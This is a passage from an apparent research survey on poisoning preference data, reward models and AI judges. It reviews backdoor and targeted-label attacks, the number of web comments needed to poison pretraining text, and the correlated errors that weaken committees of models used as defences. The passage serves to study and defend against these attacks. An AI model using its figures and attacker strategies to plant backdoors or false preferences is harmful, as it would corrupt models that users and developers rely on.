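A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a score. Before it is trained on any labels, its other layers represent much of what it learned in pretraining, such as which remedies resemble one another. Honest labels about similar remedies therefore also affect its scores for a particular herb, and can counteract a few false labels about that herb.

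Some of this starting point survives training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama and Gemma base models on identical preference data and found that differences between the base models were "surprisingly durable". This suggests that an attacker's preference data wouldn't simply overwrite what the reward model started with.

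However, the labels in those experiments didn't target the differences, whereas an attacker's would. *Best-of-Venom* tested a targeted attack. With clean data, its reward model favoured an answer that praised the targeted brand or subject over the original preferred answer in 30.5% of pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Adding about 4.6% poisoned pairs raised this to 95.2%. For answers that criticised the target, the figure rose from 13.9% to 80.4%. The pretrained weights did little to prevent this, and using a reward model with 770 million parameters instead of 3 billion didn't prevent it either.

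Starting weights are a weak anchor because nothing pulls the reward model back to them. The penalty acts on the policy at every step, while the influence of the starting weights can fade during training. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) saw this in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, where they trained models on example answers. They poisoned 100 examples so that a 3-billion-parameter model would treat any text mentioning James Bond as positive. After ten passes through the data, the model misjudged 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned him. After two passes, it misjudged only 21.4%, but its ordinary accuracy was 4.5% lower.

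### Preserving language ability

Developers often worry that preference training will damage a model's other abilities. To limit the damage, OpenAI mixed pretraining text into the last stage of InstructGPT's training. A developer can do the same with a reward model by having it keep predicting ordinary text while it learns to score answers.

Attackers can easily work around this, because a false claim about a herb can be fluent. *DPOison-VL* (2026) poisoned the preference data for models that read images as well as text. This changed the targeted behaviour without substantially lowering scores on two general benchmarks. Preserving language ability would make it harder to train a model to write nonsense, but it would protect the migraine answer only if the extra text said something about the herb.

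A more direct method is to penalise any change in the model's parameters. Yang, Xu and Lai analyse a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2$, the extra pull towards the reference policy that limited the damage from targeted label flips in the experiments described earlier. Their guarantee limits how far an attack can move the parameters from where clean training would have put them:

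$$\frac{\Delta + \lambda R}{\mu + \lambda}$$

Here $\Delta$ bounds how much the attack and any trimming of the data can shift the training gradient, $\mu$ measures the curvature of the loss, and $R$ is the furthest the parameters can move from the reference during training.

The pull improves the guarantee only if the attack could otherwise move the parameters by more than $R$. For example, when $\mu$ and $\lambda$ are both 0.001 and $R$ is 1, the pull lowers the limit on this movement from 1.5 to 1.25 for a strong attack with $\Delta$ at 0.0015, but raises it from 0.5 to 0.75 for a weak one with $\Delta$ at 0.0005.

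The experiments on three datasets show the same trade-off. When attackers had flipped 20 to 30% of the labels, combining the pull with trimming brought the model closer to the clean policy than plain DPO did. With fewer flipped labels, the defence could do more harm than it prevented, which is discouraging for a developer who expects attackers to control 1% of the data.

### Reading a reward from two models

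The closed-form policy also works in reverse. Given a model before and after training, the reward that would explain the change is

$$r(y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \text{constant}$$

DPO relies on this formula. Christian and colleagues point out that it applies, under mild conditions, to any two language models, since we can treat one as if it had been trained from the other. The log of the ratio of their probabilities is then an implicit reward.

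Developers can use this to audit a trained model. If the false migraine answer was 1,000 times less likely than the true one before training and equally likely afterwards, the labels had the effect of a reward gap of 0.69 in favour of the false answer, assuming $\beta$ was 0.1. Developers can see from the audit what changed, but not whether an attack or an honest correction caused it.

Using the formula to check labels before training is harder. The developer needs two models that were not trained on the suspect labels, such as a pretrained model and a version of it that another company has tuned. The ratio of their probabilities works like any outside reward model, with the same risk of shared mistakes. A pretrained model alone gives only probabilities, which measure how typical an answer is. If a myth appears online more often than its correction, the model may assign the myth a higher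 probability.

Ratios are also misleading for very unlikely answers. If an answer has a probability of one in a billion under one model and one in a million under the other, the log-ratio is 6.9, even though both models will almost never produce it. An answer that rises from 10% to 40% has a log-ratio of only 1.39. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) warns that DPO's implicit reward is poorly calibrated where the reference probability is small, and undefined where it is zero.

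Christian and colleagues deal with this by multiplying the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. The common answer then scores about 0.35 and the rare one almost zero. They tested the measure on a model they had trained to favour ten words related to authority, and the measure recovered those words better than the alternatives they tried. It is useful for finding changes that ordinary users will see, but if used to check labels, it would also hide a false answer that is still rare and that planted labels are about to make common.

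Wan and colleagues tried to filter out poisoned data by removing the training examples on which a single model had the highest loss. With a pretrained model that had seen none of the data, they had to discard 22.4% of all examples to remove half of the poisoned ones. After the model had trained on the poisoned dataset for two passes, discarding 6.3% was enough. After six passes, the model had learned the poisoned examples, and they had to discard 53.2%, slightly more than if they had discarded examples at random.

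Even a weak filter can help when combined with the penalty. Suppose attackers plant 280 votes about migraine, and a filter removes half of them but no honest votes on the subject. The false answer, B, still leads by 180 votes to 160, so the filter alone doesn't correct the reward model. A penalty of 0.1 alone leaves the false answer as likely as the true one, but adding the filter makes the false answer about 300 times less likely than the true one.

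### Larger models are not reliably harder to poison

If pretraining protects a model, larger and better-trained models should be harder to poison. Early studies gave this little support. In 2023, Wan and colleagues found that their 3-billion-parameter model misjudged texts about James Bond more than twice as often as their 770-million-parameter one. When they tried to disrupt tasks of every kind, however, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, lost 25 points of performance, while the smallest lost 37.

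In 2025, Fu and colleagues made the broadest comparison on preference data. They ran the attack that planted mentions of a brand or political subject, and another that used 5% of the pairs to make answers worse whenever a trigger appeared. The table gives each attack's average effect on some of the models, in points.

| Model | Rise in planted mentions | Drop in answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 66.9 | 20.2 |
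| Llama 3, 8B | 42.5 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 18.4 | 28.7 |
| Qwen 2, 7B | 52.0 | 28.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 31.0 | 27.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 78.3 | 30.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 54.0 | 33.5 |
| Yi 1.5, 6B | 2.3 | 24.1 |
| Yi 1.5, 9B | 0.7 | 26.9 |

Newer Llama models resisted the planted mentions better than Llama 2 did, but their answers deteriorated more under the other attack, possibly because better answers have more room to get worse. Truthfulness and honesty dropped less than helpfulness in every model, which is consistent with pretraining protecting facts better than manner. But in the Qwen 2.5 family, the drop in truthfulness grew from 1.9 points in the smallest model to 20.1 in the largest.

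Studies from 2026 don't show larger models becoming safer either. In *DPOison-VL*, the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL was easier to attack on one task and the 8-billion version on another. In *Phantom Transfer*, which poisoned example answers instead of preferences, the attack succeeded for a larger share of targets in larger Gemma 3 models.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) provides less direct evidence. After clean instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of a preference planted during pretraining, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Removing poison is desirable, but the result also suggests that later training can more easily overwrite what larger models learn in pretraining, at least among models this small.

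A larger model may be more confident that the herb doesn't work, but it may also need fewer examples to learn the opposite. Wan and colleagues suggest the second effect as a reason for their results, since larger models generally learn more from each example. Size is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will resist an attack on a particular subject. The reference policy's odds are a better guide, and a developer can measure them before collecting any labels by comparing the probabilities the policy gives to true and false answers about vaccines, elections or migraine.

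## Whether anchors fail independently and resist attack

An anchor stops an attack only if it is right about the pairs that the attackers mislabel. It may be wrong about them by chance, or because the attackers tampered with what it learned from. A committee of models should make fewer chance mistakes, since most members would have to be wrong about the same pair, but language models often make the same mistakes.

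### How many votes a committee is worth

The formula for annotators who copy the same chatbot, $n/(1 + (n-1)\rho)$, also applies to committees of models. Six models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 6/3.5, or about 1.7, independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to just under two.

In the earlier example, a majority of six independent models caught 83% of wrong labels and rejected 4% of correct ones. Suppose each model is still right 75% of the time, but on half of the pairs all six give the same verdict, as if five had copied the sixth, which makes the correlation 0.5. The check still catches 79% of wrong labels, but it rejects 14% of correct ones. Requiring all six to disagree with a label before rejecting it would still reject 12.5% of correct labels.

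Real models' errors have correlations not far below that. Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) gave nine language models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it differed from their majority. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected 0.02%.

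Kohli repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a task closer to checking preference labels. The correlation was 0.44, which made the nine judges equivalent to two independent ones. Their majority picked the better answer 92.7% of the time, while the best single judge did so 95.5% of the time. In a simulation where the judges kept their individual error patterns but erred independently, the majority was right 99.5% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Across all the datasets, the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real majority and the simulated one.

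Some sentence pairs are harder than others, which makes any group of judges fail on the same pairs. Kohli allowed for this by grouping the pairs by how much people disagreed about them, and found that difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap. But a pair can be hard for models even when people agree on it, so the true share may be higher.

Kohli also estimates that ten people would be worth four to six independent votes on such tasks, about twice as many as the models. This comparison overstates people's independence, because Kohli draws ten labels at random from the hundred for each pair. That method can't detect whether particular annotators, such as contractors who paste their work into the same chatbot, keep making the same mistakes.

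Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's main test, two models from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different developers. The three most closely correlated pairs all came from different developers. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data for online shops, found a larger difference, 0.53 compared with 0.34, but its 21 judge configurations were still equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges.

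### Why models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied shared mistakes on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Accurate models agree on most questions because they are right, so the researchers looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have more options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

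On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the rate by about seven percentage points, and so did sharing an architecture. More accurate models also had more mistakes in common, even when they had different developers and architectures. This makes it hard to choose a committee of models that are accurate and also fail independently.

Some of these shared mistakes may be correct answers that a faulty answer key marks as wrong. Good models will tend to agree on those answers, which could explain part of the link with accuracy. But errors in the answer key don't easily explain why models from the same developer agree more often than equally accurate models from different developers.

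*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even stronger correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. But it defines an error as the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so even perfect forecasters would err together whenever something unlikely happened. If three models all gave a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors would be perfectly correlated although none had made a mistake.

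A different kind of model might make different errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with two "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted verdict but write no text. These and three ordinary language models rated essays, conversations and other answers against the same written criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch then took each decision model's 84 most confident errors, 12 from each of seven sets of ratings, and checked how the language models had rated the same items.

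The language models repeated one decision model's errors 96% of the time and the other's 86.5% of the time. If the errors had been independent, these rates would have been about 50% and 48%. Pooling the judges' verdicts never clearly improved on the most accurate judge.

Many of these errors concerned matters of opinion. On items that several people had rated, Jev, one of the decision models, made 72 confident errors, 62 of them on items on which the raters disagreed. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest several possible causes for the shared errors, including similar training data and conventions that the human raters followed but the written criteria left out. Their data can't distinguish between these causes.

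Attackers can exploit shared mistakes without tampering with anything. An attacker who wants to promote one particular falsehood, such as the migraine cure, depends on the committee happening to be wrong about it. But one who will accept any of a hundred falsehoods can look for one that public models already rate highly, and a committee of similar models will probably approve the false labels.

### Committees with a common ancestor

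Public reward models have more in common than their names suggest. The six that Yeh and Li used to clean preference data came from six different publishers, but three of them start from Meta's Llama 3 family and three from Google's Gemma 2. At least three also learned from the same preference data:

- Skywork trained its own reward model on a collection of about 80,000 preference pairs.
- *INF Outcome Reward Model* learned from a version of that collection, to which its developers had added GPT-4o's estimates of how much better each preferred answer was.
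- The reward model by Dorka, in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, starts from the finished Skywork model and uses the same pairs to train one of its parts.

A fourth member probably did too, since a larger model in the same series, *GRM Llama3 8B rewardmodel ft*, learned from Skywork's preference data.

A flaw in that collection could therefore reach three or four of the six members. Four votes make a majority, so one poisoned dataset might make the committee reject honest labels. Such poisoning is hypothetical, but the collection has already had an accidental flaw. Skywork removed 4,957 pairs that overlapped heavily with the prompts in RewardBench, the benchmark Yeh and Li used to choose their committee.

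*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models rank answers written by their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, even after accounting for training data. A committee with three Llama-based members may therefore lean slightly towards answers that Llama wrote.

A developer can avoid some of this overlap by checking what each model learned from, and can measure the rest by testing the candidates on pairs with trusted labels. The test needs fairly few pairs, since Kohli's estimates of the number of effective votes settled after about 200 items.

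A committee of highly correlated models adds little to a single model, but even a single model can be a useful anchor. Six models equivalent to 1.7 independent ones can still stop 121 accounts from promoting the migraine herb if the models reliably score the false answer lower. They lose that ability if attackers can change what the models learn.

### Poisoning an AI judge

Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BADJUDGE*, planted a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model while training it to score answers from 1 to 5. The backdoor made the model give high scores to answers that contained a trigger. Poisoning 1% of the training data raised the average score of the attacker's answers from 1.4 to 4.6.

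This result assumes the attacker has full access to the training data and can choose which examples to alter. Tong and colleagues also tested attackers with less access, this time poisoning 10% of the data. The table shows the results when the trigger was a rare word.

| What the attacker controls | Average score before | Average score after | Top scores after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1% |
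| Text and scores | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25% |
| Text, scores and choice of examples | 1.51 | 4.90 | 94% |

The attacker in the middle row is the closest to a dishonest annotator. The same attacker's results varied widely with other triggers. A distinctive writing style raised the average score to 4.62, but an unusual sentence structure raised it only to 1.70.

That attacker also failed when the judge had to choose between two answers, as it would when checking preference labels. The judge picked the attacker's answer 27.5% of the time before poisoning and 25% afterwards. An attacker with full access raised the rate from 22.5% to 95%. The 1% result is therefore more relevant to a developer who downloads a judge from an untrusted source than to one whose judge learned from a few dishonest annotators.

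The trigger also has to appear in the answers that the judge compares. A backdoor in the judge is therefore of little use to an attacker who only votes on answers the developer wrote. It is more useful to one who contributes finished preference pairs and can put the trigger in every false answer.

Tong and colleagues removed the backdoor by merging two judges, which means averaging their parameters. Both judges started from the same base model and had learned from poisoned data, but one scored single answers and the other compared two. Merging reduced how often the attacker's answers received the top score from 93.8% to 0%, and raised agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers from 45% to 53.8%. Further training on clean data instead of merging cut the attack's success rate to about 6%, but agreement fell to 35%.

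Merging takes little compute, so a developer who trains AI judges has good reason to try it. But Tong and colleagues used only 80 prompts, and their two judges had learned different tasks. Averaging might work less well if both judges had learned the same false preference in the same way. It also replaces two committee members with one, although that may be a small loss if the two judges' errors were highly correlated.

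### Poisoning the text used for pretraining

The pretrained model learns from far more text than any judge, but this doesn't protect it from backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing in documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

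This fits the earlier argument that clean data can't outweigh a backdoor whose trigger it never contains. But medical websites and textbooks contradict a false claim about migraine, so the 250-document result doesn't show that 250 documents could change a model's answer about the herb. Later training can also weaken a backdoor. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues made a model switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually made it switch less often.

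Attackers first have to get their text into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how often a comment posted on a public website would get there. The estimate uses Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for pretraining, and multiplies three figures:

1. About 3.4% of the sampled pages had a comment section.
2. When the researchers inserted comments into copies of these pages, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text.
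3. About 5.5% of the converted pages passed the filters for language and quality.

The result is 0.13%, or about one page in 750. To get 250 documents through, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages but post about 6,300 comments, because most of the pages have no comment section. Both figures are rough, because the researchers tested only one set of filters and posted nothing on real websites, so they may have missed protections against spam. A developer could also strip out comment sections before training.

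The same study trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the training data, a model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the attacker's company in 71.5% of test pairs, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Instruction tuning, in which the model learns to follow requests from example answers, cut the difference from 19 percentage points to 2.6. For a model with 65 million parameters, it cut the difference from 18.6 points to 7.4.

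At lower doses the effect was smaller, but the models generally kept a larger share of it. At the lowest dose, 0.001% of the training text, the largest model kept about a fifth of the effect.

Even that dose is much larger than 250 short comments. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, it equals roughly 10,000 comments of the length used in the study, and an attacker would have to post about 250,000 for that many to pass the filters. That dose raised the model's preference by 11.2 points before instruction tuning but only 2.3 afterwards. This suggests that changing a model's opinion takes far more text than planting a backdoor, although the two experiments used different models and measures.

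Filters that remove one kind of poisoned data may miss another. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In the comment study, this rewriting removed the gibberish used to plant backdoors but left about two-thirds of the false claims.

### How far attackers can move the prior

Attackers can therefore influence the pretrained prior, though not by voting. They have to publish text before the developer collects the training data, without knowing which pages will pass the filters. Instruction tuning may then remove most of the effect. Planting labels is more direct because the developer trains on them as evidence of what people want.

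A developer can use as an anchor a model whose pretraining data ends before a subject becomes controversial, so later propaganda can't affect it. But that model will also have no information about a supplement that went on sale last month. Updating it with recent web pages adds that information, but also gives attackers another chance to publish propaganda before the pages are collected.

Attackers' labels can eventually affect the prior as well. If attackers change a widely used chatbot, people may post its false answers online, where the next model learns from them. The earlier attack would then have partly shaped the developer's anchor, even if the developer didn't reuse the old model as a reference policy.

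Even if attackers can move the prior, they may gain little by doing so. In the migraine example with a KL penalty strength of 0.1, they need 280 planted votes when the reference policy favours the true answer by 1,000 to one, and 214 when it does so by 100 to one. Opening 66 more accounts is probably easier than getting enough propaganda into the pretraining data to shift the odds that far. With a penalty strength of 0.5, the same shift reduces the number of votes from 5,020 to 1,560, so a developer who relies more on the prior gives attackers more reason to target it.

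### Attacking the labels and the anchor together

An outside reward model may be a better target for attackers. If the developer removes every label that conflicts with the model's judgments, reducing its accuracy on migraine from 80% to 50% cuts the number of votes attackers need from more than 600 to 121. Its accuracy on other subjects could stay the same, so its benchmark score would barely change.

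To attack both, someone would need ways to influence the labels and whatever the anchor learned from. They would have to guess which anchor the developer will use and reach it before the developer stops updating it. The false preference would also have to survive any filtering, merging and further training. If the anchor is a trusted set, the attacker would have to corrupt or impersonate enough of the trusted people, such as those who supply eight of the 15 labels on migraine.

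The two parts of the attack also have to share a target. Sanderson and colleagues' two-stage attacks depended on a shared plan. They are the closest evidence described so far, because the example answers they poisoned also shaped the reference policy.

Multiplying the chances of separate attacks can also underestimate the chance of a joint one, because an organisation with the money and patience for one attack is more likely to manage the other. Suppose one attacker in ten can poison the labels and one in ten can poison the anchor. If these abilities were unrelated, one attacker in 100 could do both. If half of those who can poison the labels can also poison the anchor, one attacker in 20 can do both.

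Using different kinds of anchor would make it harder to attack them all at once. Someone who can post comments on thousands of websites may have no way to bribe a neurologist or alter a private preference dataset. Adding another reward model trained on the same public data as the existing ones would give much less protection.

Researchers could test this by training the same model four times, once for each combination of clean or poisoned labels and a clean or poisoned anchor. They would repeat the test for each kind of anchor, using attackers who know the defence. They would also compare two committees of equally accurate models, one whose members were trained on shared data and one whose members were trained on separate data. In each case, they would measure how many planted labels it takes for the policy to give the false answer to open questions more often than the true one.

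If poisoning the anchor barely changes that number, developers can concentrate on protecting the labels. If it cuts the number from 600 to 121, as in the migraine calculation, they need to protect the anchor's training data just as carefully. The researchers should also measure the committee's errors on the poisoned subject separately, because models whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 on ordinary pairs could all be wrong on a subject poisoned in their shared training data.

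## The values anchors bring in, and honest disagreement

Even an anchor that no attacker has tampered with favours some answers over others, often for reasons the developer never chose. Where it overrides the annotators' labels, the trained model learns the anchor's preferences rather than those expressed in the labels, whether the annotators were lying or sincerely disagreed.

### Freedom and love

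Christian and colleagues measured how much a reward model's preferences depend on the language model it starts from. They tested ten leading reward models from RewardBench, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. Each model scored single words as answers to 54 versions of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half about the best thing and half about the worst.

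The words came from dictionaries that psychologists use to analyse text. One dictionary sorts words into agency, which covers individual goals (success, skills, freedom), and communion, which covers relationships (love, friends, family). On questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on questions about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

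The difference is one of degree, because both groups of models had more communion words than agency words among the ten highest-scoring words in their shared vocabulary. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers scored every token (a word or part of a word) in the models' vocabularies. The choice of base model accounted for about 27% of the variation in how much the reward models' token rankings differed. One developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variants of "Freedom".

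A second dictionary covers moral concerns. On questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. These results are harder to interpret because, for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same models also ranked the words higher as answers to "the worst thing". They may give those words higher scores regardless of the question.

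The split between agency and communion existed before any preference training. Christian and colleagues found it in the probabilities that small Llama and Gemma models give to 82 of the nouns, in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions. They also used implicit rewards to compare Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters with Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion. In all 21 combinations, the Llama model leaned towards "Freedom" and the Gemma model towards "Love", and the gap mostly grew with model size.

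### What preference training left in place

Christian and colleagues tested whether preference data would erase the difference by training their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. They scored the entire vocabulary at regular intervals during training. With about 77,000 pairs from Skywork's collection, the gap narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then persisted. With subsets of another collection, more data narrowed it further, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs.

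A third base model, Qwen 2.5, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did. Training on the Skywork pairs didn't narrow its gap with Llama, and after about 100,000 pairs from the other collection it still differed from both Llama and Gemma.

The gap was also large in two public reward models that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training included a term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues suspect that this term also helped preserve the base models' values, but say that only a more targeted experiment could confirm it. If they are right, developers who add such a term to preserve a model's language ability also preserve values that nobody chose.

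The study is limited by its use of one-word answers, which suit only some questions, although the earlier study found similar patterns in somewhat longer answers. A high score for "Freedom" doesn't show what a model would tell someone choosing between taking a job abroad and staying with a sick parent. The reward models trained for the study had only 2 or 3 billion parameters. The study also followed only one pair of values through training and compared just three families of base model.

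### Whose opinions reward models match

Survey data show more directly whose opinions a reward model reflects. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven public reward models to score the possible answers to 493 opinion questions, and compared the scores with the answers of 60 groups of people surveyed in the United States. Some models matched people in general much better than others, but the groups they matched best were largely the same. The average correlation between the models' rankings of the groups was 0.67. It was 0.83 for groups defined by political party and 0.91 for income groups.

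The closest match was with people from the American South who had less formal education. Elle found no evidence that prompts could steer the models away from their biases. The seven models are old, and newer ones may match different people. If newer models also resemble one another in this way, a committee of them will underrepresent the same groups as its individual members.

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to such biases. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 reward models and similar systems on pairs of sentences, one of which repeated a stereotype, in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*. The leading models tended to score the stereotype lower than the other sentence when it concerned race or religion, but higher when it concerned gender or a profession. These tendencies nearly cancelled out in the average, which made biased models look neutral.

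Across the 24 models with published RewardBench results, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.56 with avoiding racial stereotypes and −0.37 with avoiding gender stereotypes. Higher-scoring models thus showed less racial stereotyping but, if anything, more gender stereotyping. The INF reward model, one of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez examined most closely, was also on Yeh and Li's committee. A committee chosen for its benchmark scores could reject honest labels that go against a gender stereotype, and the developer couldn't detect this from the scores.

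### What AI judges favour

AI judges also show biases that have little to do with opinions. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent language models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had the same models rank all the answers. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models ranked it. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for a Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because both ranks refer to the same answer, better writing by some models can't explain the difference.

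The judges didn't know which model had written which answer, so hiding names doesn't prevent the effect. Naming the models on a subset of 200 questions slightly reduced it, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Ansari and colleagues suspect that the judges respond to familiar style or formatting. The effect matters when a developer uses one company's model both to write some of the answers and to check their labels.

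Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places. Some long answers may have deserved the gain, and the researchers had not finished collecting doctors' verdicts. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares AI judges with human raters in several languages. When people rated two answers as equal and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer one 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. The bias varied between judges, and two small models favoured long answers slightly less than people did.

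Many judges also favour whichever answer they read first. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges compared each pair in both orders, and in 15.0% of comparisons they chose the first answer both times, against 4.2% for the second. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions and GPT-4.1-mini on 17, which could be chance. Developers can deal with this bias by asking twice with the order swapped and ignoring verdicts that change. Letting the judge reason before it decides also helps. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that this made judges more robust to every type of bias tested, including position and length bias.

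A bias towards length is harder to remove, and a filter can turn it into a strong preference that no annotator expressed. Suppose people have no real preference on 200 pairs, so 100 labels favour the longer answer and 100 the shorter. The developer then removes the labels that conflict with the verdicts of a judge with the bias measured in *PRIMEAPE*. About 69 labels for longer answers remain, but only 31 for shorter ones. The reward model learns to score longer answers about 0.8 higher. If the two answers were equally likely before training, a policy trained with $\beta$ at 0.1 will give the longer one more than 2,000 times as often.

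For political content, the developer has no agreed neutral point to correct towards. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges chosen for their different politics, with Grok 4.1 furthest to the right and GPT-4.1-mini furthest to the left. On a scale where positive numbers mean left-leaning, their average scores were 50.1 for a left-wing answer, −62.3 for a right-wing answer and 15.5 for a balanced answer. So the balanced answer didn't average zero, even with politically varied judges. This doesn't establish which way the judges lean, since a right-leaning judge might also place a balanced answer on the left, and the answer itself may not have been perfectly balanced.

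*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) compared six language models with American survey respondents. On the 293 questions that divided the parties most, each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans 75 to 82% of the time. The answers moved to the right when the prompt presented the person asking as a conservative Republican, so the wording of a judge's instructions could change the anchor's political leaning.

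Some of the lean may come from pretraining. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that base models' policy recommendations also lean left, though generally less than those of chat models. An AI model rated the recommendations, which makes the evidence somewhat circular. Still, a developer worried about political slant might prefer a base model to a chat model as an anchor, and should measure the slant of whichever model they choose before using it.

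### Durable values and targeted attacks

Values that survive 77,000 preference pairs may still offer little protection against attackers. Probably few of those preferences depended on agency or communion, and *Best-of-Venom* showed that a small amount of targeted data can reverse what a reward model previously favoured.

Honest annotators usually judge whatever pairs the developer gives them rather than targeting a particular value. Even if most of them would prefer a model that talks about family to one that talks about achievement, they may never see a pair that lets them express that preference. Inherited values can therefore persist through a large amount of honest feedback, yet a small, focused attack can still change them. A developer can correct the imbalance by giving annotators pairs of equally good answers that differ mainly in the value concerned.

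The KL penalty affects honest and dishonest votes alike, so any increase that makes an attack harder also means the public needs a larger majority to change the model's values.

### A sincere minority of one in ten

The conflict is sharpest when a filter deletes labels. Suppose a user asks whether to move an ageing father into a care home. Answer A focuses on what the user can manage, and answer B stresses a child's duty to look after a parent at home. Of 1,000 annotators, 900 choose A. The other 100 sincerely choose B, perhaps because they come from communities where families rarely use care homes.

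The developer checks the labels against an outside reward model that scores A higher, and deletes the 100 that conflict with it. If one attacker had cast those 100 votes from 100 accounts, the filter would have deleted the same labels. The filter uses only the prompt, the answers and the votes, which are the same in both cases, so changing its settings could not distinguish them. Flipping the labels instead of deleting them would be worse, because it would count the minority as supporters of A.

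Robust averaging has the same problem, and *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) gives a short proof. The paper studies systems in which many computers jointly train a model and some may send false updates. An averaging rule is robust to a given number of attackers if its result stays close to the average of the honest updates, whichever updates those are. The permitted error is proportional to how much the honest updates differ.

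Suppose 90 of 100 participants report 0, ten report 1, and the rule has to withstand ten attackers. The 90 might be the only honest participants, and because they all agree, the permitted error is zero and the rule has to return 0. If all 100 are honest, the true average is 0.1 and the ten have no influence on the result. A developer who prepares for 30 attackers must be willing to ignore 30 dissenters whenever the other 70 agree.

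In practice, filters can remove far more honest participants than that. *PoCQ* (2026) compared three defences for the same kind of system, with participants who held different kinds of data. The most aggressive defence caught 58% of attackers' updates on average but also rejected 77% of honest ones. Another caught 39% and rejected only about 1% of honest ones, so careful design can greatly reduce the loss of honest updates.

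Deleting the minority's labels doesn't always change the final model much. In the care-home example, even the unfiltered vote gives A odds of nine to one. If the reference policy gives the two answers equally often, training with $\beta$ at 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power, so the final model almost never gives B, with or without the filter. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes the related point that methods designed to respect diversity can still select a single target from several acceptable answers.

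The filter makes more difference when people are closely divided. Suppose their labels split 550 to 450 across many similar pairs, and the outside model sides with the majority on 80% of the pairs. Removing the labels that conflict with the model leaves 440 to 90. With the same $\beta$, a policy trained on the original labels would give the minority's answer about 12% of the time, and filtering would reduce that to about one time in eight million.

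### How much disagreement there is

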